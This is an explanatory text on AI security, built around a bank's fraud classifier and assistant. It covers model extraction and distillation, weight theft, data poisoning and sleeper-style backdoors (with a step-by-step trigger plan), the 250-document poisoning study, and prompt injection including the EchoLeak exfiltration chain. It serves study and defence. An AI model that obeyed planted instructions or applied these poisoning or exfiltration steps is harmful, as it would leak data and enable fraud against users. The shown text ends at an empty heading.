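In a model extraction attack, someone who can only send inputs and read outputs builds a copy of the model. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how few queries this can take. (An API is the interface through which other programs use a service.) Their simplest target was logistic regression, which multiplies each of an input's d features by a weight, adds a constant β and converts the sum z into a probability:

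p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + β

The attacker has d + 1 unknowns to find, namely the d weights and β. Rearranging the formula gives:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + β

The attacker chooses the x values and the service returns p, so each query yields one linear equation. With d + 1 queries, the attacker can solve for all the unknowns, provided that none of the equations follows from the others. Random inputs almost always meet this condition.

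Suppose a small fraud model has two features, the amount of a payment in thousands and the number of payments in the past hour. Three queries are enough:

| Amount | Recent payments | p returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1192 | −2.0 | β = −2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2689 | −1.0 | w₁ = −1 + 2 = 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₂ = −0.5 + 2 = 1.5 |

The attacker now has the whole model and can work out in private which payments would score below the bank's threshold. Rounding the probabilities to two decimals would hardly help, since the same three queries would still give weights of about 1.00 and 1.50.

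Tramèr and colleagues tried this on the commercial services of Amazon and BigML, using models they had trained in their own accounts. Copying two logistic regressions on Amazon took 650 and 1,485 queries, and the longer attack lasted two and a half minutes. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. A decision tree, which sorts inputs through a series of questions, has no such equation to solve. But its confidence values helped the researchers distinguish the paths through the tree, and they copied the larger of two trees on BigML with 4,013 queries in about 35 minutes. At BigML's prices of $0.10 to $5 per thousand queries, that would have cost between $0.40 and $20.

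A provider can return only the label, without the probability. Tramèr and colleagues could still match several kinds of model on more than 99% of possible inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries. The extra queries would make the bank's fraud classifier much harder to copy, because a thief sees only whether a payment goes through and has to attempt a payment for every query.

### Agreement and performance

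A copy can be as accurate as the original without always giving the same answers. Suppose the bank's classifier and a rival's each get 950 of 1,000 payments right. If they make the same 50 mistakes, they agree on every payment. If they have no mistakes in common, they disagree on 100 payments and agree on only 90%.

A thief who copies a bank's fraud-screening model needs the copy to agree with the original, because he is looking for the original's particular mistakes, whereas a competitor who wants to sell fraud screening needs only accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues measure agreement both on inputs like those in the training data and on inputs spread evenly over the full range of possible inputs. Agreement can be much lower on the second set, which may well matter more to the thief because he expects to find the mistakes among unusual payments.

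A copy's high agreement with the original model may also not last. *Attacking Machine Learning models as part of a cyber kill chain* (2017) notes that developers may retune a model daily, which gives attackers little reason to pursue a perfect copy. It also reports that perfectly copying a neural network with just 20 hidden nodes (the units between input and output) took 54,100 queries on average.

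Large language models have billions of weights, which are hard to copy exactly for several reasons. The models' equations are not linear, so an attacker cannot solve them as in the worked example. Different weights can also produce the same behaviour. For example, swapping two hidden nodes along with their connections changes no output, so an attacker cannot tell from the outputs which arrangement the owner has. A chat service also usually returns only the chosen words, without the exact probabilities of all the alternatives. Where a service does reveal enough probabilities, an attacker may be able to recover parts of the last layer with algebra, because that layer is linear, but the layers beneath it remain hidden.

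### Imitation from outputs

Someone who wants a large model's abilities can train another model on its answers without having its weights. This is called distillation. The student model trains in the usual way, but on the teacher's answers instead of human labels.

Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, counts distillation as authorised if it happens within one company or under a permissive licence for an open model. The teacher model's developer can also train the student on the teacher's internal activations, whereas an outsider normally has only the teacher's text output.

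In 2026, American developers accused Chinese competitors of distilling their models on a large scale without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three companies held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a limit on each account would have caught little. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns because coordinated accounts sent huge numbers of near-identical prompts aimed at a few valuable skills, such as coding.

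Anthropic bases its attribution on IP addresses, shared infrastructure and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

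The US government made a broader accusation on 8 September, when a joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cyber defence agency CISA named those three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. CyberScoop quotes the advisory as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’* reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations "groundless" and a pretext for monopoly. Moonshot declined to comment. In Chen and Li's (2026) fuller account for the state-run Global Times, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, the ministry describes distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use.

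OpenAI followed with an accusation against Moonshot on 30 September. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, OpenAI had found more than 15,000 users sending similar prompts designed to expose its models' hidden reasoning. It linked a core group of them to Moonshot but was unsure whether everyone involved belonged to one group. It also said nobody had broken into its systems or encryption. Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation, according to International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

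Some of these claims are better supported than others. It is plausible that many coordinated accounts harvested answers, and the developers are well placed to see it, though International Business Times UK notes that nobody has independently published server logs or account records. It is harder to show that the answers went into a particular product. Business Today suggests that the campaign may have helped train Moonshot's Kimi K3, but Moonshot released that model on 16 July, and the burst of requests that OpenAI describes came on 24 and 25 July, so those requests can only have helped a later model. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) cites researchers who had already complained in July of a lack of evidence about Kimi K3.

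Anthropic's weakest claim is that the Chinese laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on American models, because its post contains no measurement of how much distillation contributed. A proper test would compare two student models, one trained with the harvested answers and one without, and only the accused companies could run it on their own models. Anthropic also competes with these companies and uses the same post to argue for export controls on chips, so its estimate is not neutral.

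Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) relays a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to generate early training data for its own model. If Kimi K2.5's licence permits that use, it counts as authorised distillation under the Frontier Model Forum's definition.

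Defences are just as hard to assess from outside. International Business Times UK reports that, according to Anthropic, early evidence showed a reduction in harvested data of around 90% to 99% after the company introduced new safeguards. That figure can cover only the harvesting that Anthropic recognises. Tom's Hardware also describes companies buying logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts. Those conversations are normal use, so the traffic doesn't look like harvesting.

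### System prompts and hidden reasoning

A system prompt reaches the model as text in the same input as the user's message. If a customer asks a bank's assistant to repeat or translate everything above their question, only the model's training and perhaps an output filter can stop the assistant from revealing the prompt. The model might also make up a plausible prompt, so testers without access to the real one check whether separate sessions produce the same wording.

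The bank should assume that customers can read the prompt. It should leave out passwords and the fraud threshold, and let ordinary software decide who may release a payment. This follows "open design", another of the classic design principles that Papernot applies to machine learning, which says that a protection mechanism's design should not have to be secret.

Providers have reason to guard a model's hidden reasoning, because it would make valuable training data for a competitor. Some return it to the customer's software as an encrypted block, which the software sends back with the next message. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that the provider's service would also decrypt these blocks in other sessions, for other users and with other models from the same provider, and that a compatible model could reveal their contents. Developers had published session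 logs containing such blocks without realising what was inside, and the paper shows that third parties could recover login credentials and personal data from them.

Qu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EchoCoT*, used a different method to extract hidden reasoning, with a success rate of up to 80% on datasets they had not used to develop the attack. For commercial models, they had no original text to compare with, so they could check only whether the extracted text was about the length the provider reported and whether it fitted the available summaries. These checks give reasonable evidence of a leak, but weaker evidence than a word-for-word match would.

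### Theft of the weights

An attacker who steals a model's weights gets an exact copy without having to query it. According to the research organisation RAND (2024), training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but a thief who had the weights could run such a model for an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. The thief would also escape the owner's monitoring and restrictions.

Large models are somewhat harder to steal because they take longer to transfer. According to RAND, the largest models are terabytes in size, and sending two terabytes over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 44 hours. If the owner limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to one megabit per second, the transfer takes about half a year. The bank's fraud classifier lacks this protection because it might be small enough to send as an email attachment.

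RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, including bribery, malicious suppliers and a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It then defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker that each should withstand. According to *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, SL1 protects against amateurs, SL3 protects against cybercrime syndicates or insiders, and SL5 is for a developer that is a priority target of a state's cyber operations. SL2 and SL4 cover attackers of intermediate capability.

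To build the levels, RAND interviewed 32 experts and asked them to rate how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A protective measure belongs to the lowest level at which the attack it counters scores above 1. Eight attacks scored 1 for the three weakest classes of attacker but higher for states, so a developer that aims only for SL3 can leave out the measures against those attacks.

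The scores are expert judgements, and the experts differed most over physical break-ins, suppliers, human spies and the most capable attackers. Each score is for a single operation against an average technology company, so a state that tries repeatedly has a better chance of success than the scores suggest. RAND warns that its assessments may be too low, since most advanced state attacks never become public. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to turn SL5 into requirements for data centres, describes the level only as a posture that "could plausibly thwart" the most capable attackers.

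It is hard to say which level any developer had reached by 2026. The speaker in *Security* could offer only a personal estimate because the matter is "not publicly stated anywhere". A public claim would also need careful reading, because reaching a level means having a set of measures in place, and no ordinary test can reproduce a major state's best effort to get past them.

After a theft, a model's owner may at least want to prove that a suspect model is a copy. Papernot describes watermarking, in which the owner trains the model to give an unusual response to a secret trigger and later tests the suspect model with that trigger. Thieves can currently often remove this response more easily than owners can make it durable.

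### Training methods

Weights are files that a company can keep on a few secured machines. Training methods are harder to contain, as *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains, because a valuable technique may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, and the people who know it can change jobs. The study, also for RAND, identifies 44 ways to steal such knowledge and proposes another five security levels, again matched to classes of attacker.

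The main protection is compartmentalisation, which means giving each researcher only the knowledge they need. This is ordinary good practice at the lower levels, but at the top two it could require isolated buildings and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Researchers who can't discuss their work make slower progress, so a company might reasonably accept more risk for its methods than for its weights.

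### Conversations and encrypted traffic

Customers' conversations can leak through ordinary software faults. In March 2023, for example, a bug exposed some ChatGPT users' data to other users. Conversations can also leak when planted instructions make an assistant pass on what it has read. The bank can prevent many such leaks outside the model. If the software fetches only the logged-in customer's records, the assistant never receives other customers' transactions and so cannot reveal them.

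An eavesdropper on a café's wireless network may learn something about a message even when the encryption works, because encryption hides the content but usually not the length. Many assistants send an answer token by token as they generate it. Suppose the bank's assistant replies "Your card is now frozen" and sends each word, with its preceding space, in a separate packet. The pieces are 4, 5, 3, 4 and 7 characters long, so if encryption adds 30 bytes to each, the eavesdropper sees packets of 34, 35, 33, 34 and 37 bytes. An eavesdropper who has collected the assistant's usual answers from their own account can look for the same sequence. The time between packets may give further clues.

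Testers can measure this leak the same way they measure membership inference, by the share of conversations on a sensitive topic that an attack identifies at a low false-positive rate. The bank can reduce the leak by sending several tokens at once, which slightly slows the reply, or by padding every packet to the same length, which sends more data. Padding doesn't hide the number of packets, so an attacker could still tell a long answer from a short one.

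## Integrity of the training data and the weights

A bank can keep its fraud classifier secret and still run a version that someone has tampered with. An attacker might replace the finished model file or influence the training that produces it. Checking the file catches a replacement but not interference with the training.

### Intact files and hidden influence

File integrity means that a file's bytes have not changed since somebody approved them. To check this, the bank can use a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash. Changing even one weight gives a different hash, so the bank can record the hash when it approves the classifier and check every morning that the file still produces the same one. A digital signature also shows who released the file. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify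 the signature.

Behavioural integrity means that nobody has a hidden influence on what the model does. Banerjee and Aarne's definition of AI integrity requires systems to be free from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise their outputs or behaviour.

A correctly signed model can still contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input. Suppose a gang plants false examples in a supplier's training data, and the model learns a backdoor from them before the supplier computes the hash and signs the file. When the bank later checks the signature, the check correctly succeeds because the file is exactly the one the supplier released.

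### Poisoning step by step

Poisoning is an attack on a model during training. NIST (2025) traces the first known case to 2006, when researchers attacked a system that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. A gang could plant a backdoor in the bank's fraud classifier like this:

1. **Access.** The gang opens a few dozen accounts, so that payments its members confirm enter the data for the classifier's monthly retraining.
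2. **Insertion.** Gang members make large payments to unfamiliar foreign shops, always at 3:14 in the morning and always for an amount ending in 37 cents. The bank holds the payments, and the members confirm that they are genuine.
3. **Training.** The next version of the classifier learns to treat this combination of time and amount as a strong sign of honesty.
4. **Trigger.** Months later, the gang makes payments with stolen cards at 3:14 for amounts ending in 37 cents, and the classifier lets them through.

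All the poisoned records are true, since the account holders made those payments. The training set is therefore accurate and complete, as the ISO definition of integrity requires, but a model trained on it still has a backdoor.

Logistic regression gives a simple example of the training step, because the weighted sum z determines the score. Suppose a typical fraud has z = 3 and a score of 0.95, so the bank holds the payment. If the poisoned records give the trigger a weight of −4, the same fraud with the trigger has z = −1 and a score of 0.27. Honest customers almost never make payments that contain the trigger, so the clean records do little to move its weight back towards zero.

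An attacker can try to corrupt a large language model through the public web, where developers collect much of their training text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. But the attacker can't be sure a developer will collect the altered text or that it will survive filtering. Banerjee and Aarne report that a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 2025 by placing text in public code repositories. Their source is an account Pliny co-wrote.

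The data for later training stages, such as example answers and human ratings, is mostly private, so an attacker usually needs an insider. User feedback is one exception, because users could coax a chatbot into giving biased answers and then reward those answers with a "thumbs up". Poisoned data can also come through a supplier. *Understanding the Security Implications of the Machine-Learning Supply Chain* (Herpig, 2020) counts data, tools, services, software and hardware as parts of the supply chain, and warns that attackers can insert poisoned data or backdoors at individual stages.

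### General damage and planted behaviour

Some poisoning attacks make a model worse overall. In an early attack on a spam filter, researchers created spam emails containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to block legitimate messages. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack in which a single poisoned example raised a simple classifier's error rate to between 15% and 20%. The attacker knew the training data and the learning algorithm.

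NIST classifies general damage as a violation of availability, because it can make the model useless. Developers can usually detect it by monitoring accuracy. NIST classifies targeted poisoning and backdoors as violations of integrity, and these are harder to notice. A targeted attack changes the result for a few chosen inputs, such as payments to one shop that the gang owns. A backdoor works on any input to which the attacker can add the trigger. In text, the trigger might be a particular word, a sentence or a writing style, according to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026).

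Banerjee and Aarne call general damage "sabotage" and planted behaviour "subversion". The most severe kind of subversion they describe is a secret loyalty, in which a model works for the attacker across many situations without a trigger. They judge that current models lack the abilities this would require but may soon acquire them.

They also consider criminals unlikely to attack the integrity of leading AI models, because theft and ransomware pay better for less effort. That may be right for those models, but criminals would profit directly from a backdoor in a bank's fraud classifier.

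### Measuring a backdoor

Researchers describe how well a backdoor works with several numbers:

- Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model behaves correctly.
- The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the planted behaviour appears.
- Near-trigger accuracy is the share of inputs with a similar but different trigger on which the model still behaves normally.
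- The attacker's effort is the number of poisoned examples, or their share of the training data.

An attacker who plants a backdoor wants both clean accuracy and the attack success rate to be high. Suppose a bank's classifier gets 99.9% of ordinary payments right both before and after poisoning, but after poisoning it passes 190 of 200 frauds that carry the trigger. Its clean accuracy is unchanged, while the attack success rate is 95%. The bank can measure only the clean accuracy because it doesn't know the trigger. Researchers can report both figures because they planted the backdoor themselves.

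### The 250-document study

Earlier work on poisoning language models often stated the amount of poisoned data an attacker would need as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%. This made large models look fairly safe, because 0.1% of a 260-billion-token training set is 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used.

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data. They trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in at random points. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

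Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The backdoor was supposed to make the model produce gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. To test it, the researchers compared the perplexity of the models' output on 300 prompts with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict. If a model gives every token a probability of one in 50, for example, the perplexity is 50. The researchers counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

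With 250 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. With 100 documents it failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is a much smaller share of the data for the larger models:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
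| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect it. One likely reason is that clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so the model can't learn from it how to respond to the trigger. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn more from each example.

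The figure of 250 documents applies to making a model produce gibberish, which is easy to measure and fairly harmless. Souly and colleagues leave open whether a more complex behaviour, such as an agent acting maliciously in certain situations, would take more documents. They also didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger, and continued training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor.

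They did test a more dangerous behaviour at the fine-tuning stage, training an existing model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate.

Banerjee and Aarne read the study as suggesting that a small number of samples can poison a language model of any size. That is a reasonable guess, because the results barely changed over a twentyfold range of model sizes, but the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, which is small next to the leading models. The fine-tuning result matters more for the bank. If it fine-tunes its assistant on 100,000 old chats, it can't assume that a few hundred planted ones will be too diluted to matter.

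### Certificates from a vote

A vote among many models can certify a prediction against changes to the training data, just as randomized smoothing can certify one against changes to the input. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into separate parts and trains one model on each. A hash of each example assigns it to a part, so adding or removing one example affects only one part. All the models then classify the input, and the prediction is the class with the most votes.

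In the worst case, a single poisoned example gives the attacker complete control over one model. The attacker can then take that model's vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If n₁ is the winner's number of votes and n₂ the runner-up's, the result withstands k poisoned examples whenever:

n₁ − n₂ ≥ 2k + 1

Suppose the bank trains 100 classifiers to sort payments into several types of fraud or "honest". For one payment, the leading class gets 71 votes, the runner-up gets 20, and other classes get nine. The gap is 51, which equals 2 × 25 + 1, so k = 25. After 25 poisoned examples, the vote is at worst 46 to 45, and the result doesn't change. A 26th poisoned example could make the vote 45 to 46 and change the result.

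The count covers examples that the attacker adds or removes. Altering an example counts as one removal and one addition, because the altered version may land in a different part. The same vote therefore withstands only 12 altered examples.

According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), voting also protects against backdoors, assuming that the trigger has no effect without poisoned training data. If the bank receives a payment containing the trigger and the gap in the vote is large enough, models trained on the clean data would have given the same answer.

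This protection makes predictions less accurate because each model sees only a small part of the data. With 50 models on the CIFAR-10 photographs, Levine and Feizi got 70.16% of test images right, and half the images had a correct prediction that withstood at least nine changes. With 250 models, accuracy fell to 55.65% and the median number of changes withstood fell to five. More models allow larger gaps, but only if the models remain accurate enough to agree. The method does much better when the attacker can change labels but not add or alter images, because every model can then learn from all the images. In that case, 250 models reached 90.33% accuracy and withstood a median of 124 changed labels.

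The winner must lead by 501 votes to withstand 250 added documents, so the developer needs at least 501 models. Few developers would divide the training data of a large language model into that many parts. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) use the method for fine-tuning instead. They split 50,000 examples of an agent's tool choices across 500 copies of a small language model. For the median request, an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 examples to make the agent choose a different valid tool. The vote picked the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Each answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor, but would take about 0.3 seconds if the copies ran in parallel.

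All 500 copies started from the same pretrained model, and the certificate covers only the fine-tuning data. A backdoor from pretraining would be in every copy and could change every vote at once.

In practice, voting can help more than the certificate guarantees. Ghitu and Wicker also poisoned 10% of a set of human preference data, far more than a vote among 20 models can provably withstand. The highest attack success rate fell from 48.9% for a single model to 5.73% for the vote. Differential privacy also limits the effect of each poisoned record.

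### Detection and its limits

Developers can look for poisoned examples before training. NIST describes a method in which the developer trains with and without each example and discards those that lower accuracy. This works against poisoning that reduces overall accuracy, but it would probably miss the gang's payments, because a good backdoor leaves accuracy on ordinary payments unchanged.

Even a very accurate filter may let through enough poisoned documents to compromise a model. If it catches 99.9% of them, an attacker who needs 250 in the training set has to publish about 250,000. By Banerjee and Aarne's calculation, that is only 0.00029% of the text for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens. The filter still makes the attacker do a thousand times as much work, and 250,000 planted documents are easier to notice than 250. But the calculation assumes that each document has an independent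 chance of passing the filter, and an attacker who has found one kind of document that passes can make more of them.

Some poisoned training data contains nothing that looks suspicious. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. They also describe backdoors that a model acquires by generalising from training data that contains neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour.

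After training, testers can try many inputs, but they are unlikely to find a secret trigger by chance. Banerjee and Aarne expect methods that examine the weights and the model's internal activity to work better, although a determined attacker can design a backdoor to evade those too.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that detecting a backdoor can be practically impossible. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

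The first construction works for any model and uses digital signatures. The company adds a hidden check to the classifier, which approves an application if its details contain a valid signature. If the signature scheme is secure, nobody without the private key can find even one input for which the classifier's output differs from the original's. This result assumes the bank can only send inputs and read outputs. An expert who examined the model's internals might find the signature check.

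Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a company can hide a backdoor from a bank that has the weights and all the training data, but only for certain simple models built on random features. The company follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the method uses. To tell the backdoored model from a clean one, the bank would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

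The proofs show that a bank can't rule out a backdoor just by testing a model from a supplier it doesn't trust. They don't show that every backdoor is undetectable, or that someone could build the second kind into a large language model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest some defences that don't depend on detection. The bank could supply the random numbers for training and demand a proof that the company trained the model correctly. It could also add noise to each application before classifying it, but this works only if the bank knows roughly how large the company's changes will be. A little further training may not help, because the signature-based backdoor can survive it.

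An attacker who can only poison the data has fewer options than a malicious supplier. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attacks in which information about the trigger enters training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. The model must learn the trigger rule from those examples, so a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn it by repeating the procedure. A rule too hard for the defender to learn this way is also too hard for the attacker to plant. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked reliably and resisted reconstruction.

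This result doesn't contradict Goldwasser and colleagues, whose attacker controls the random numbers or the model itself. It also concerns working out what the trigger is, not discovering that a backdoor exists. A bank that suspects nothing has no labelled examples of the trigger, but after a wave of thefts at 3:14 in the morning, it might have enough examples to identify the trigger and block it.

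### Signatures and records of provenance

Hashes and signatures are still necessary, because an intruder may skip poisoning and replace the finished model with a backdoored one. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing the model at each stage of development, regularly comparing the running copy with the approved hash, and requiring more than one person to authorise each release. During training, there is no fixed hash to compare with, because the weights change at every step. A full record of each step, including the weights, data and random numbers, would take an enormous amount of storage for a large model.

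The hash of the weights also doesn't detect changes to the system prompt, which shapes a system's behaviour too. Someone can alter the prompt, as happened at the AI company xAI, so the bank should sign and check it as well.

Provenance records show where the training data came from and what happened to it. For each web document, a developer can store the address and the time of collection. For synthetic text, the developer should record which model wrote it, because a compromised model might pass on hidden traits to models that train on its output. The developer can also log every filter and change applied to the data and keep hashes of the stored files.

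These records are most useful once someone has found a problem. If the bank discovers that a gang controlled 40 accounts, it can identify which monthly versions of the classifier learned from those accounts' payments and retrain without those payments. But provenance records don't show that the data is harmless. The gang's payments came from real customers through the normal channel, so their records would be flawless.

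Banerjee and Aarne claim that integrity gets too little attention, and less than confidentiality does. They argue that companies already protect availability because outages cost them money, and that RAND has a framework for keeping weights confidential, but nobody has written an equivalent for integrity. They give no figures for spending or staff, and researchers have studied poisoning for two decades, so the claim is more convincing about security standards than about research. RAND's measures would help with part of the problem, since access controls that stop a thief from copying the weights can also stop an intruder from replacing them. However, these measures don't protect against a poisoned document that a developer downloads from the public web.

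## Integrity of the instructions a running system follows

A bank can confirm that nobody has changed its AI assistant's weights, but the assistant's behavior also depends on the text it reads, some of which comes from strangers.

### One channel for instructions and data

The assistant's model receives the system prompt, the customer's message and any fetched records as one sequence of tokens. The bank's software labels each part by source, and developers train models to give some labels more weight than others, but this does not guarantee that the model will treat a fetched record only as information and not as instructions.

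Database programmers solved a similar problem by fixing a command's structure before inserting what a user typed, so that the typed text can't become part of the command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains why this solution doesn't carry over to language models. A database language has a grammar that separates commands from data, but ordinary language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

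Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant about a card payment, and the merchant has written an instruction in the reference field to release another payment that the bank is holding. If the assistant does so, the merchant has carried out a prompt injection. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind indirect, because the attacker places text where the agent will find it rather than communicating with the agent directly.

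It is also a confused-deputy attack, in which someone tricks a trusted program into misusing its authority. The merchant has no right to release payments, but the assistant does when it acts for the customer. The bank checks which program is making the request, not who originated it, so the request passes its permission check.

Planted text doesn't have to look like an instruction, and honest text often does, such as the payment details on an invoice. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines an injection as planted content meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. In one example, a user tells an agent settling a dispute over a damaged item to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which shows an authorised total of $899.99. The buyer's evidence gives the authorised total as $1,074.99. This claim contains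 no instruction, but it is an attack because the buyer has no authority to set the refund.

### Biba's rule

The classical rule for such cases is K. J. Biba's from 1977, which says that low-trust data must not influence high-trust actions. In the version that Narisetty and colleagues apply to agents, a program that reads data below its own level of trust drops to that level, and a program may not change anything above its level. With L for the program's level, d for the level of the data and r for the level that an action requires:

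after reading: L becomes min(L, d)

an action is allowed only if L ≥ r

Suppose strangers have level 0, customers level 1 and the bank level 2, and releasing a payment requires level 1. The assistant starts at level 1 because it is carrying out a customer's request. If it reads only the bank's own ledger, it stays at min(1, 2) = 1 and may release the payment. If it also reads the merchant's reference field, it drops to min(1, 0) = 0 and may no longer release the payment.

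An ordinary agent breaks this rule because it keeps all its authority after reading the stranger's text. But following the rule strictly would make many agents useless. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. The agent can't do this task unless the stranger's email influences its action. The usual solution is to ask the user to approve the action, but people who see many such requests tend to stop reading them.

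### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's mail and files. They named it EchoLeak, and its official identifier is CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, trace how the information flowed:

1. An outsider sends an employee an email that contains instructions for the assistant.
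2. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question about the company's work. Copilot retrieves the outsider's email and places it in the same prompt as internal documents.
3. Following the planted instructions, Copilot writes an answer that includes an image, and puts confidential details from the documents into the image's web address.
4. The employee's software fetches the image automatically, and this request carries the details to the outsider's server.

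The employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. Microsoft had a classifier for planted instructions, a filter for outside links and a list of sites the software could load images from. The attack got past all three. It got past the list because a Microsoft service on it would forward the request.

Integrity failed first, when a stranger's text changed what Copilot did, and confidentiality failed next, when data leaked. No access permission failed, because the employee was entitled to read the documents and Copilot was entitled to read them on her behalf. Copilot had just read an outsider's email, so Biba's rule would have stopped the leak at the third step if the company had classed sending data to an outside address as a high-trust action.

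Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim published it on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of attackers turning prompt injection into actual data theft in a product. This overstates it, since by their own account there is no evidence that anyone used the flaw against a real customer. *Trust No AI* (2024) also describes an earlier flaw in the same product, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024, where a planted email led to a similar leak once the user clicked a link. EchoLeak was new in that it needed no click.

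### The AgentDojo benchmark

Most developers of defences test them on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates four workplaces: an office with email and calendar, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 tasks for the agent and 27 goals for the attacker. In the banking setting, for example, a user asks the agent to pay a bill, while an attacker plants text instructing it to send them as much money as possible. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 cases, including 144 in banking, which has 16 tasks and nine goals. A later version has 949 cases.

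Small programs compare the state of the simulated workplace before and after each run, for example to see whether the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this over a language model as judge because planted text might also hijack the judge. They report three numbers for each agent:

- the share of tasks it completes without an attack
- the share of cases in which it completes the task despite an attack
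- the share of cases in which the attacker's goal succeeds

The results depend heavily on the setting. When the agent used OpenAI's GPT-4o, attacks succeeded in 92% of the Slack cases, where attackers control much of the text the agent reads. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that AgentDojo should not serve as a fixed test, because a defence that stops any particular attack is easy to build.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

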